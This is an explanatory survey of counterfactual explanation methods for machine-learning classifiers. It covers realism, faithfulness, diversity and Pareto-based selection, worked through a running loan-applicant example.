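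These results date from 2022 and come from NICE's developers, who had to program two of the rival methods themselves. They also ran DiCE and the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise without access to gradients, which explains much of those methods' running time. The figures for GeCo are harder to explain. Schleich and Zhang reported that it found a counterfactual for every case in their tests, but the text of the NICE paper gives it even lower coverage than the paper's tables, at 32% and 36%.

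### Learned search

The methods described so far all start a new search for each person. Reinforcement learning moves most of the work to a training phase, in which a program tries changes, receives rewards, and learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next change. Verma and colleagues developed one such policy, FastAR. Its training accounts for sparsity, closeness to the data manifold and causal relations between features, according to *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026).

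Some learned methods, including *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, produce all the changes in one pass. The policy of Saleem and colleagues takes small steps instead. Each step raises or lowers one feature by a fixed amount, usually 1% or 10% of its range, and then queries the model. If incomes span 200 and the step is 1%, the policy could raise the applicant's income from 30 to 36 in three steps. Its reward is 10 points when the decision flips, minus penalties for the number of changed features and the distance, and it loses 1 point if it runs out of steps.

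Saleem and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the policy the model's current decision along with the person's features. They trained policies with and without this information on seven data sets, ten times each. Policies given the decision found valid counterfactuals more often on all seven data sets, in 95% to 100% of cases depending on the data set, compared with 88% to 99% for policies without it. They also changed fewer features on five data sets and made smaller changes on four.

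Giving the policy the decision probably helps because the training cases come from both classes. A search ends as soon as the decision flips, so the decision given to the policy stays the same until then and mainly indicates whether to aim for approval or refusal. A lender that explained only refusals could train the policy on refused applicants alone, and the decision would then add no information.

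In the same tests, DiCE and ReLAX, another reinforcement-learning method, found valid counterfactuals for every case they were given. Saleem and colleagues' policy changed fewer features than either method on four of the seven data sets. Their use of cosine distance calls for some caution, though, because it compares only the proportions between features, so doubling every value counts as no change.

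### Guarantees, queries and categories

| Method | Needs besides queries | Always finds a counterfactual | Queries per explanation | Categorical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | nothing | no, it can step over a small approved region | 10,000 per ball or layer | not supported |
| GeCo | real cases | no | 15,300 to 62,800 in tests | copies real values |
| Keane and Smyth | real cases | no | one for each pair it tries | copies real values |
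| NICE | correctly classified cases | yes | at most 210 for 20 differing features | copies real values |
| Saleem and colleagues | training cases and a training phase | no | one per step, after training | mostly moves through numbered codes |

Moving through numbered codes treats categories as if they had an order. If renting is 0, owning is 1 and living with family is 2, a policy that starts from renting has to try owning before living with family. A learned policy also reflects the model it was trained on, so the lender may have to train a new policy whenever it updates the model.

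A lender that has its training data can run NICE with little computation and without access to the model's internals. An applicant doesn't have that data, so she could run only Growing Spheres, of the methods in the table, to check the lender's explanation herself. She would have to submit tens of thousands of made-up applications.

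## How are counterfactuals kept realistic, and what does that cost?

Growing Spheres, like most methods that only minimise distance, stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary. The input it finds may not resemble any real person. Features in real data are correlated, but the smallest change often alters only one of them. Models are also less reliable where they had little training data, especially near the boundary. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) point out in *FACE* that a loan applicant who makes such a change may get the loan and then default on it.

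Suppose that among the lender's past applicants, debt rises by 1 for every 4 of income, and that our applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 12, fits this pattern exactly. If her debt has to follow the pattern, each extra 4 of income raises her score by only 0.10, so she needs 12 more instead of 6. The nearest realistic income route is an income of 42 with a debt of 15, which gives 2.10 − 1.50 − 0.60 = 0. Its MAD-weighted L1 distance is 1.95, against 0.60 for the raise alone. The extra cost depends on how strictly the method enforces the pattern:

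| How far her debt may stray from the pattern | Closest counterfactual with 4 applications | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | income 42, debt 15 | 1.95 |
| 1 | income 38, debt 13 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 or more | income 36, debt 12 | 0.60 |

The pattern describes how applicants differ from one another, not what happens to one person who gets a raise. She could earn 36 and not borrow more. A strict rule would also forbid the sensible advice to pay off 3 of debt, because a debt of 9 normally goes with an income of 18. Someone with those values and 4 applications scores −0.60.

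### Approvals that no real case supports

Some models also approve inputs without support from the data. Suppose a lender's forest refuses incomes up to 35 but, because of a few accidental splits, approves those between 31 and 32. If no real applicant in that range was rightly approved, "earn 31" is a valid and very close counterfactual that reflects only a quirk of the forest. An applicant whose income then rose to 33 would be refused again.

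Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual *unjustified*. A justified one has a continuous path to a real case that the model correctly places in the desired class, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. A program can't check every point on a path, so they accept a chain of sampled points that all get the same decision, each within a small distance ε of the next.

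To measure the risk, they drew a ball around each person that reached the nearest correctly classified case of the other class. They sampled points in the ball and looked for chains linking the valid counterfactuals to real cases, widening the search where necessary.

| Data and model | People with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average unjustified share of nearby counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
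| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

Pockets are therefore common, but a search doesn't necessarily end in one. Laugel and colleagues ran three methods, including their own Growing Spheres, on the cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the Boston and reoffending data, 84% to 100% of the counterfactuals these methods produced were justified, but on the iris data the share was as low as 63%.

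Justification is a weaker requirement than realism. A linear model's approved region is a single piece, so every approved input has a path to a real approved applicant, including the applicant from the first section with an income of 10 and a debt of −1. To exclude her, a method needs a measure of how unusual an input is.

### Scoring how unusual the result is

One such measure is the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the point is about as typical as its neighbours. If the point is twice as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, its LOF is about 2.

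Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, minimise a cost that combines LOF with the Mahalanobis distance, using a mixed-integer program like those in the section on exact methods. In simplified form, the cost is

$$d_M(x, x') + \lambda \cdot \text{LOF}(x').$$

DACE's first term, the Mahalanobis distance, penalises changes that go against the correlations in the data, and its second, LOF, penalises an unusual destination. Suppose income has a standard deviation of 15, debt has a standard deviation of 6, and their correlation is 0.625, so that debt rises on average by 1 for every 4 of income. The Mahalanobis distance is 0.51 for raising income to 36 and leaving debt at 12, and 0.80 for an income of 42 with a debt of 15, so the raise alone still has the lower distance. Many people in such data have an income of 36 and a debt of 12, so the LOF term would probably not penalise the raise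 much either. If the correlation were 0.95, with the same average pattern and the same spread of incomes, the distance would be 1.28 for the raise alone and still 0.80 for the joint change. DACE would then choose the joint change, unless LOF counted heavily against it.

DACE counts a counterfactual as realistic if it is typical compared with the nearest cases in the data. A strange counterfactual can therefore pass as realistic if it falls near a small cluster of odd or wrongly recorded cases.

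### Paths through dense data

A destination can be typical and still be out of reach. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who learn that they should double their salary. Plenty of people earn that much, but these applicants may first need new skills. FACE therefore also considers the route. It links real cases that lie close together, gives each link a cost, and finds the cheapest chain of links from the person to a real case with the desired decision. In the version they used for their toy example, the cost of a link is

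$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \quad \text{if } \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated density of the data, on a scale from 0 to 1, halfway along the link.

Suppose the lender refused two applicants with incomes of 34 and 38 and debts of 13 and 14, and approved one with an income of 42 and a debt of 15. It also approved an unusual applicant with an income of 36 and a debt of 12. Everyone has 4 recent applications. The density is 0.5 along the pattern and 0.05 around the unusual applicant. With MAD-weighted L1 as the distance, each step along the pattern has a length of 0.65 and a weight of 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.45, so three steps have a total weight of 1.35. The direct step to the unusual applicant has a length of 0.60 and a weight of 0.60 × 3.00 = 1.80. FACE therefore returns the income of 42 with a debt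 of 15, although it is over three times as far away.

That answer depends on ε, the longest link allowed. With ε at 0.7, FACE finds the path just described. With ε at 0.6, the steps along the pattern are too long and only the direct link remains, so FACE returns the unusual applicant. With ε at 0.5, it finds no counterfactual. On the toy data of Poyiadzi and colleagues, by contrast, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser ones produced a good one, and still looser ones produced a bad one. Users can also set a minimum density for the destination, which would exclude the unusual applicant at all three values of ε.

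People can edit the graph. A lender can delete every link that changes someone's sex, and an applicant who doesn't want to divorce can delete the links that change marital status. But according to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a common implementation of the graph needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so its users search only a sample. A table with a row and a column for each of 100,000 applicants would have ten billion entries.

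FACE also assumes that one person could follow a path made up of different people. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, calls the link between such paths and actionability a hypothesis. Its method adds up how unlikely each small stretch of a path is, weighted by the stretch's length. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial points and images of digits, neither of which can show whether people can follow such paths.

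### Searching among compressed cases

Instead of penalising unusual inputs, a method can search only among inputs that a generative model is able to produce. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a variational autoencoder, whose compressed version of a case is a few numbers called the *latent code*. REVISE starts from the person's code and changes the code by gradient descent until the rebuilt case gets the desired decision. If $f$ turns a code $z$ back into a case, the search solves

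$$\min_{z}\; \text{loss}\bigl(M(f(z)),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, f(z)).$$

C-CHVAE, one of the methods in the DiCoFlex comparison, also searches among codes but needs no gradient. It draws random codes at growing distances from the person's code until a case rebuilt from one of them gets the desired decision.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the lender's pattern and encodes applicants with 4 recent applications as one number, $z$, from which it rebuilds their income as $30 + 4z$ and their debt as $12 + z$. Our applicant has $z = 0$, and her score is $-0.30 + 0.10z$. The search stops at $z = 3$, where her score reaches 0, with an income of 42 and a debt of 15. It cannot reach the raise alone, because no value of $z$ gives an income of 36 with a debt of 12.

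These methods treat a counterfactual as realistic if the autoencoder can reconstruct it, so the autoencoder's errors carry over into the explanation. If it had wrongly learned that debt rises by 1 for every 2 of income, raising the code would increase the score through income by as much as it lowered it through debt. The score would stay at −0.30 for every code, and the search would find no counterfactual, even though an increase of 6 in income would get the applicant approved.

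### Density thresholds and normalizing flows

An autoencoder never states how likely a case is. Artelt and Hammer instead estimate the density of real cases in the desired class and require the counterfactual to reach a threshold δ:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; p(x' \mid y') \geq \delta,$$

where $h$ is the model's decision. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*. It models the density as a mixture of bell curves (Gaussians). To make the problem easier to solve, it uses only the highest curve at each point instead of their sum. Each curve then marks out an ellipsoid of acceptable inputs. The program finds the closest counterfactual in each ellipsoid and keeps the best.

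This method requires choosing the number of curves, and it works badly with many features or with data that don't form such shapes. Wielopolski and colleagues therefore replace the mixture with a *normalizing flow*, a chain of reversible functions that turns a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data. The density of a case is the height of the bell curve at the matching point, divided by how much the functions stretch the space there. For example, if a flow maps a standard bell curve variable $z$ to an income of $30 + 10z$, an income of 40 matches $z = 1$, where the bell curve is 0.242 high. The flow stretches the scale tenfold, so the density is 0.0242.

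Their method, PPCEF, turns both constraints into penalties:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') + \lambda \Bigl[ \max\bigl(0.5 + \varepsilon - p_d(y' \mid x'),\, 0\bigr) + \max\bigl(\delta - p(x' \mid y'),\, 0\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Here $p_d$ is the model's probability for the desired class and ε is a small margin. Each penalty drops to zero once the counterfactual meets its requirement, and when all of them are zero, only the distance matters. Cross-entropy, a standard training loss, keeps rewarding extra confidence. When Wielopolski and colleagues used it for the first penalty, the average L1 distance on a law-school data set rose from 0.37 to 0.97. The weight λ also has to be large enough. On the same data, only 48% of counterfactuals were valid at λ = 1, but all were valid at λ = 100.

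They compared PPCEF with other methods on logistic regression models. The table gives the average L1 distance and the share of counterfactuals that reached the density threshold:

| Data set | Van Looveren and Klaise | Artelt and Hammer | PPCEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.23, 49% | 0.20, 40% | 0.37, 100% |
| Wine | 0.82, 1% | 0.68, 1% | 1.65, 100% |
| HELOC credit data | 0.26, 29% | none found | 0.90, 100% |
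| Digits | 2.53, 11% | 3.30, 4% | 8.27, 100% |

PPCEF's counterfactuals were 1.6 to 3.5 times as far from the original inputs as those of Van Looveren and Klaise, so Wielopolski and colleagues' phrase "minimal compromise on proximity" seems optimistic. Brughmans and colleagues also found a trade-off between realism and either proximity or sparsity on their 40 data sets.

PPCEF's perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because the test uses the flow's own density, which PPCEF optimises. Artelt and Hammer's counterfactuals may satisfy their mixture and still fail the flow's test. On HELOC, PPCEF's counterfactuals all passed the density test, but their average LOF was about 65 million, which would make them extreme outliers. This is probably because the data contain many identical records, so the neighbours lie almost no distance apart and any point beside them looks isolated.

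Wielopolski and colleagues set the density threshold δ to the median density of the training data, so about half of the real cases would fail the test. Parmentier and Vidal's isolation forest rejected 10%. People with uncommon but genuine profiles, such as a high earner who has just moved to the country, fall where the data are sparse. A method with a strict threshold would steer applicants away from such profiles, even if one would suit them best.

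### Rules from experts

A density model learned from data is hard for a loan officer to inspect or correct. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a method that represents the relations between features as a graph. Experts can supply or edit this graph, and DANCE can also learn it from data.

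The graph holds two kinds of relation. A linear relation ties one feature's value to another's, for example by having debt rise by 1 for every rise of 4 in income. A conditional relation gives the probability of a value given other values, which can rule out combinations such as a pregnant man. DANCE penalises violations of these relations in a loss that also covers the decision, proximity, sparsity and diversity. It minimises the loss with a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, an optimiser that tries more values like those that have led to low losses so far.

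For our applicant, an expert could delete the link between income and debt because a raise doesn't force anyone to borrow. The raise to 36 would then satisfy the rules again. DANCE's graph describes plausible data and is not a causal model, so the expert still has to know which relations would hold for a person who changes. Violating a rule also only adds a penalty, which a large enough gain in proximity or sparsity can outweigh under the default equal weights.

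Bobek and colleagues report that DANCE matches or beats existing methods on 140 data sets. They also used it with an email marketing company to suggest improvements to campaigns that a model predicted few recipients would open. Marketers are unlikely to adopt advice that contradicts their brand guidelines, so such a user has reason to want fixed rules.

### Realistic or faithful to the model

All these methods add information that the model may not have learned. If the lender tells our applicant that she needs an income of 42 with a debt of 15, she doesn't learn that its formula would approve her at an income of 36 if her debt stayed the same. An auditor loses even more, because realistic inputs can hide defects such as the better predictions for higher numbers of crimes that Sun and colleagues found in their test.

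*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties. A counterfactual is plausible if it fits the real distribution of the desired class, and faithful if it fits what the model has learned about that class. Every valid counterfactual gets the desired decision from the model, but the decision alone doesn't show whether the input is typical of what the model associates with that class.

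Their method, ECCCo, measures this with the model's *energy* $\mathcal{E}_\theta$, which is the raw output for the desired class with the sign reversed. Low energy means that the model strongly associates the input with that class. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty using *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out cases to work out which labels are plausible for an input. Ω grows when more than one label is plausible.

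Without enough weight on distance, the energy term can push a counterfactual much too far. If the lender's score is the raw output for approval, each extra thousand of income lowers the energy by 0.05 and adds 0.1 to the distance. When the weight on energy (λ₂) is more than twice the weight on distance (λ₁), raising income always improves the objective, so the counterfactual income has no upper limit. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way.

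Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to inputs generated from the model, by starting at random points and moving towards lower energy with some added noise. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real cases of the desired class. The table shows results for California house prices, and lower scores are better. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches in a compressed space. The jointly trained ensemble consists of networks that also learned to generate realistic inputs.

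| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 |
| Jointly trained ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary ensemble, ECCCo was 9% more faithful than the search method of Wachter and colleagues but 72% less realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues think the unrealistic counterfactuals accurately reflect how poorly the model has learned what real houses look like. For the jointly trained ensemble, ECCCo improved on both measures. A lender could test a model this way, since one whose faithful counterfactuals look absurd deserves less trust.

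The evidence against forcing realism is weaker than the argument against it. For the ordinary ensemble, REVISE halved the implausibility and was still slightly more faithful than the search of Wachter and colleagues. ECCCo has an advantage on its own faithfulness test because it minimises the energy from which the test draws samples. On handwritten digits, the gap in unfaithfulness between ECCCo and the other methods was at most about 2%. The test needs the model's gradient, so it doesn't work for tree ensembles.

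### Changing the model instead

If a model's faithful counterfactuals are unrealistic, the lender can also retrain the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while a network is learning and use them to correct it. In the loan example, the program might find that a refused applicant would be approved with an income of 36 and a debt of 12. It pairs this counterfactual with a real approved applicant and adjusts the network to give the real applicant lower energy for approval and the counterfactual higher energy. As training continues, the inputs that the network most readily approves should come to resemble real approved applicants.

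The training objective adds three terms to the usual loss. The first is the energy gap between real cases and counterfactuals. The second uses the slightly changed inputs from the early steps of each search and trains the network to keep its decision the same for them. The third keeps the energies from growing without limit. The program protects features that nobody can change, such as age, by ignoring differences in them when it compares the counterfactual with the real case. The network then learns to rely more on other features.

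Altmeyer and colleagues compared the result with a conventionally trained network, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table covers their four real data sets of people or houses. The second column gives the counterfactuals' average distance to real cases, the third measures how much they differ as a group from real cases, and the fourth gives the L1 distance to a valid counterfactual when age can't change.

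| Data set | Distance to real cases | Difference from real cases as a group | Cost with age fixed | Valid counterfactuals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | no clear change | −34% | no clear change | 99%, 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | −50% | +18% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −25% | −66% | 100%, 94% |

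The paper's largest reduction in implausibility, 90%, was on artificial data arranged in circles. The gains on real data are smaller but mostly clear. On the census data, however, almost a third of the searches ended without a valid counterfactual, compared with 1% before. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as a consequence of removing counterfactuals that needed only small changes but were implausible, and say that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. On that data set, the network also became more sensitive to age, although the training was meant to make it less sensitive.

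Counterfactual training also worked when used only for the second half of training, so a lender might be able to apply it to an existing model. But the new network makes different decisions, and its counterfactuals don't explain a refusal by the old one. Protecting age doesn't remove features that stand in for it, such as years of employment. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that a model owner could misuse the method to base explanations on features that are harder for some groups to change.

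## Can one set of counterfactuals be close, sparse, realistic and diverse at once?

A lender that sends an applicant a single counterfactual has already decided how much extra distance to accept for realism or sparsity, either by setting weights in its search or by putting one goal before another. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate how much this decision affects the result. They took one case from each of two data sets and combined the same two goals, closeness and data density, in five ways: a weighted sum, each goal under a constraint on the other, and each goal alone. The resulting counterfactuals were scattered across the data.

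Like Dandl and colleagues, they prefer to offer several counterfactuals and let the person choose. They also cite a user study by Bove and colleagues, in which people shown more than one explanation understood a classifier's decisions better and were more satisfied. But several explanations help only if they differ, so a method needs a way to measure diversity.

### The DiCE objective

DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at the same time by minimising

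$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired decision, and the second is their average distance from the query point. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of $K$, a matrix of the similarities between counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

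These are the values for the loan applicant's three single changes, with distances in MAD-weighted L1:

| Pair | Distance between the two | Determinant | Average distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 36; debt 9 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Income 36; 2 applications | 2.60 | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| Debt 9; 2 applications | 2.75 | 0.93 | 1.38 |

All three changes bring her score to exactly 0, so the first term is the same for every pair. With a diversity weight $\lambda_2$ of 1, the best pair is income with debt if the distance weight $\lambda_1$ is above about 0.17, income with applications if it is between about 0.08 and 0.17, and debt with applications if it is below about 0.08.

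Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1 after trying a grid of values. They use the same weights for everyone because they think giving people explanations produced with different settings would be a problem. With these weights and the distances in the table, which add up the changes in the three features, the applicant would hear about income and debt. DiCE averages the changes instead, which divides every distance by three and moves the two thresholds to about 0.91 and 0.59. With the same weights, she would then hear about debt and applications but not the raise, which is her closest option.

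The validity term can also move a counterfactual further than approval requires. DiCE uses a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero once the model's raw output is 1 or more on the desired side. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because other losses keep pushing the output towards complete certainty. If the lender's score is the raw output, an income of 36 still has a loss of 1. Each extra MAD of income reduces the loss by 0.5 and adds only 0.17 to the weighted average distance, so a search for a single counterfactual would raise her income to 56.

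### How DiCE performed

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets: census incomes, LendingClub loans, German credit and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They used a small neural network as the model and requested up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 cases per data set. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, however many they requested. When they used random restarts or dropped the diversity term, the share of valid, distinct counterfactuals fell as they requested more. On COMPAS, which has only one numerical feature, neither alternative found more than six valid, distinct counterfactuals for any case. On the loan data, DiCE's sets of ten were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as those of the alternatives.

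DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the original cases, and Mothilal and colleagues regard this trade-off between diversity and closeness as inherent. One of their examples is a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, whom the model predicts to earn at most $50,000. One of her four counterfactuals is a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. She cannot act on that advice, and to avoid it she would have to tell DiCE to keep her age and sex fixed.

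They also tried to measure how much a set of counterfactuals reveals about the model. They trained a very simple classifier on the counterfactuals and the original case, then tested how well it predicted the model's decisions for random points near that case. It did about as well as LIME, although it learned from at most ten counterfactuals and LIME uses 5,000 samples. The classifier stands in for a person who draws sensible conclusions from examples, so the result doesn't show that real people would do as well.

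### Forbidding earlier answers

Russell gets several counterfactuals from a linear model without a diversity term. His program finds the closest counterfactual, adds constraints that exclude it, and solves again. How different the next answer is depends on what the constraints exclude. If they ruled out only an income of exactly 36, the next answer would be an income very slightly above 36. If they rule out any raise, the next answer is a debt of 9. If they then also rule out paying off debt, the next is 2 applications.

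This method needs no weight for diversity, but the first answer can block useful later ones. In the earlier case, the applicant's income can't rise above 34, so the closest counterfactual is an income of 34 with a debt of 11. If the program then excludes changes to income or debt, it never finds the counterfactual with a debt of 9, which she could reach without a raise.

In Mothilal and colleagues' tests on linear models, Russell's method found at most four counterfactuals for anyone in the COMPAS data. DiCE's sets were more diverse on every data set, and on the census and loan data they were also closer and sparser. Their greater closeness is surprising because each of Russell's counterfactuals is the closest one that its constraints allow. Every exclusion probably forces later counterfactuals farther away.

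### Three meanings of "diverse"

In their review, Laugel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of diversity. Counterfactuals may lie far apart in the feature space, require different actions from the person, or strike different balances between goals such as closeness and realism. One set can be more diverse than another by one of these definitions and less diverse by a different one.

Counterfactuals with incomes of 36 and 80 are 4.4 MADs apart, farther apart than any pair in the table, and their determinant is 0.97, but both require the applicant to earn more. A method designed to offer different actions would choose the raise and the debt repayment, which are only 1.35 MADs apart. A method designed to balance the goals differently in each counterfactual might offer what she would see as two versions of the same raise: an income of 36 with her present debt, which is close, and an income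 of 42 with a debt of 15, which fits the usual pattern in the data.

In the review's table of 33 methods, 24 aim for counterfactuals that differ in their feature values. Laugel and colleagues think this rarely meets a user need, except when a developer is debugging a model. They prefer counterfactuals that suggest different actions, because people can see that the options differ. Counterfactuals that balance the goals differently would also help people choose, but only if people can recognise those goals. An applicant can't tell by looking at two counterfactuals which one lies in a denser part of the data.

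Methods that agree on the kind of diversity may still measure it differently. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020), a visual tool for exploring a model's decisions, follows DiCE in its search but adds up the distances between counterfactuals instead of taking a determinant. This sum can be higher for a set with duplicates. It is 5.5 for a set containing a debt of 9 and two copies of the answer about applications, but only 2.7 for a set without duplicates that contains an income of 36, a debt of 9, and an income of 34 with a debt of 11. The determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.38 for the second. Its weakness is that it can only stay the same or fall when a set grows. If the applicant is offered all three single changes, it is 0.73, which is lower than for any two of them.

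### Searching for a Pareto front

Weighting the goals means choosing a trade-off before seeing the options. MOC, a method proposed by Dandl, Molnar, Binder and Bischl in 2020, postpones that choice. As Dandl and colleagues describe it in their software paper, MOC minimises four quantities at once without weighting them: how far the prediction is from the desired range, the Gower distance from the query point, the number of changed features, and the distance to the nearest real cases. One counterfactual *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The counterfactuals that no other dominates form the *Pareto front*.

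The table applies this to six valid counterfactuals for the applicant. Realism is measured by how far her debt would be from the earlier pattern, in which debt rises by 1 for every 4 of income.

| Counterfactual | Distance | Features changed | Departure from the pattern | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 36 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| Income 34, debt 11 | 0.65 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Debt 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | no |
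| Income 38, debt 13 | 1.05 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Income 42, debt 15 | 1.95 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 2 applications | 2.00 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The front leaves out the advice to pay off 3,000 of debt because the raise is closer and more realistic and also changes only one feature. Someone with no prospect of a raise therefore doesn't see the advice most useful to her. To put it on the front, she would have to tell the program that her income can't change, which MOC allows.

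If invalid candidates are allowed to stay, her unchanged application is also on the front. It has a distance of 0, changes nothing and fits the pattern, so no counterfactual can dominate it. MOC can therefore penalise candidates whose predictions miss the desired range by more than a chosen margin.

MOC searches with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance. In each generation, it resets some features to the person's own values to keep the changes sparse. Among equally ranked candidates, it favours those farther from their neighbours, both in feature values and on the four goals. It can stop when the *hypervolume*, the volume between the front and a poor reference point, no longer grows. It returns every undominated candidate from all generations, but these aren't guaranteed to cover the whole front.

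MAPOCAM guarantees Pareto-optimal answers. *P2CE* (2026) compares it with a faster search on three goals: average distance, largest single change and number of changes. MAPOCAM reached a higher hypervolume, but it produced more outliers and took 100 seconds in one test where the faster search took less than one. None of the three goals measures realism, so a front with a higher hypervolume can still consist of unrealistic counterfactuals.

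### Choosing one point

Someone still has to choose from the front. The lender could go back to a weighted sum, but *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) points out that weights are hard to set when the goals have different scales. It also describes a *lexicographic* approach, which optimises the most important goal first and then the next, while letting the first get worse by a limited amount. This requires solving a separate problem for each goal. If the lender puts closeness first but accepts a distance of up to 1.05, and then optimises realism, the applicant's counterfactual is an income of 38 and a debt of 13.

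Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a way to choose a counterfactual without asking the user for preferences. His group introduced it in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024). They run several explanation methods, filter the pooled counterfactuals and keep the Pareto front. If the front is still too large for the user to look through, they apply the *Ideal Point Method*, in which they combine the best value on the front for each goal into an ideal point and choose the counterfactual nearest to it.

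Suppose the filter removes the answer about applications, because the applicant can't undo them. The ideal point then has a distance of 0.60, one changed feature and no departure from the pattern. If the program divides each goal by its range on the front and uses straight-line distance, the raise to 36 is 1.00 away from the ideal. An income of 38 with a debt of 13 is 1.25 away, and an income of 42 with a debt of 15 is 1.41 away, so the program picks the raise. But dividing by the range is a choice of weights. It makes one additional changed feature count as much as 1.35 of distance, which the applicant never agreed to.

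### Requirements that no explainer can meet together

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, approach the question by proof. They define an *explainer* as any function that takes a case and a model and returns a set of explanations, each of which names some feature values. Every feature has a finite number of possible values. They then state nine axioms:

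| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation names only values that the person has. |
| Coreness | An explanation names only values shared by everyone who gets that decision. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the named values, and nothing else, flips the decision whatever the new values are. |
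| Novelty | An explanation names only values that the person doesn't have. |
| Strong Validity | Everyone with the named values gets a different decision from hers. |
| Weak Validity | Giving the person the named values, with the rest unchanged, flips her decision. |

They prove that no explainer can combine Success with any of the following:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
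- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

All other combinations of axioms are compatible, except those that accept one axiom and reject another that it implies, such as Strong Validity without Weak Validity. All seven impossible sets include Success, because an explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms.

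One counterexample proves that no explainer can satisfy Novelty, Strong Validity and Success together. Suppose a lender approves people only if they have a job and own their home, and refuses someone who owns her home but has no job. The explanation "with a job" doesn't guarantee approval for everyone, because the lender refuses people with a job who rent. Only "with a job and your own home" guarantees approval, but she already owns her home, so this explanation violates Novelty. An explainer that satisfies Novelty and Strong Validity therefore can't give her any explanation, which violates Success.

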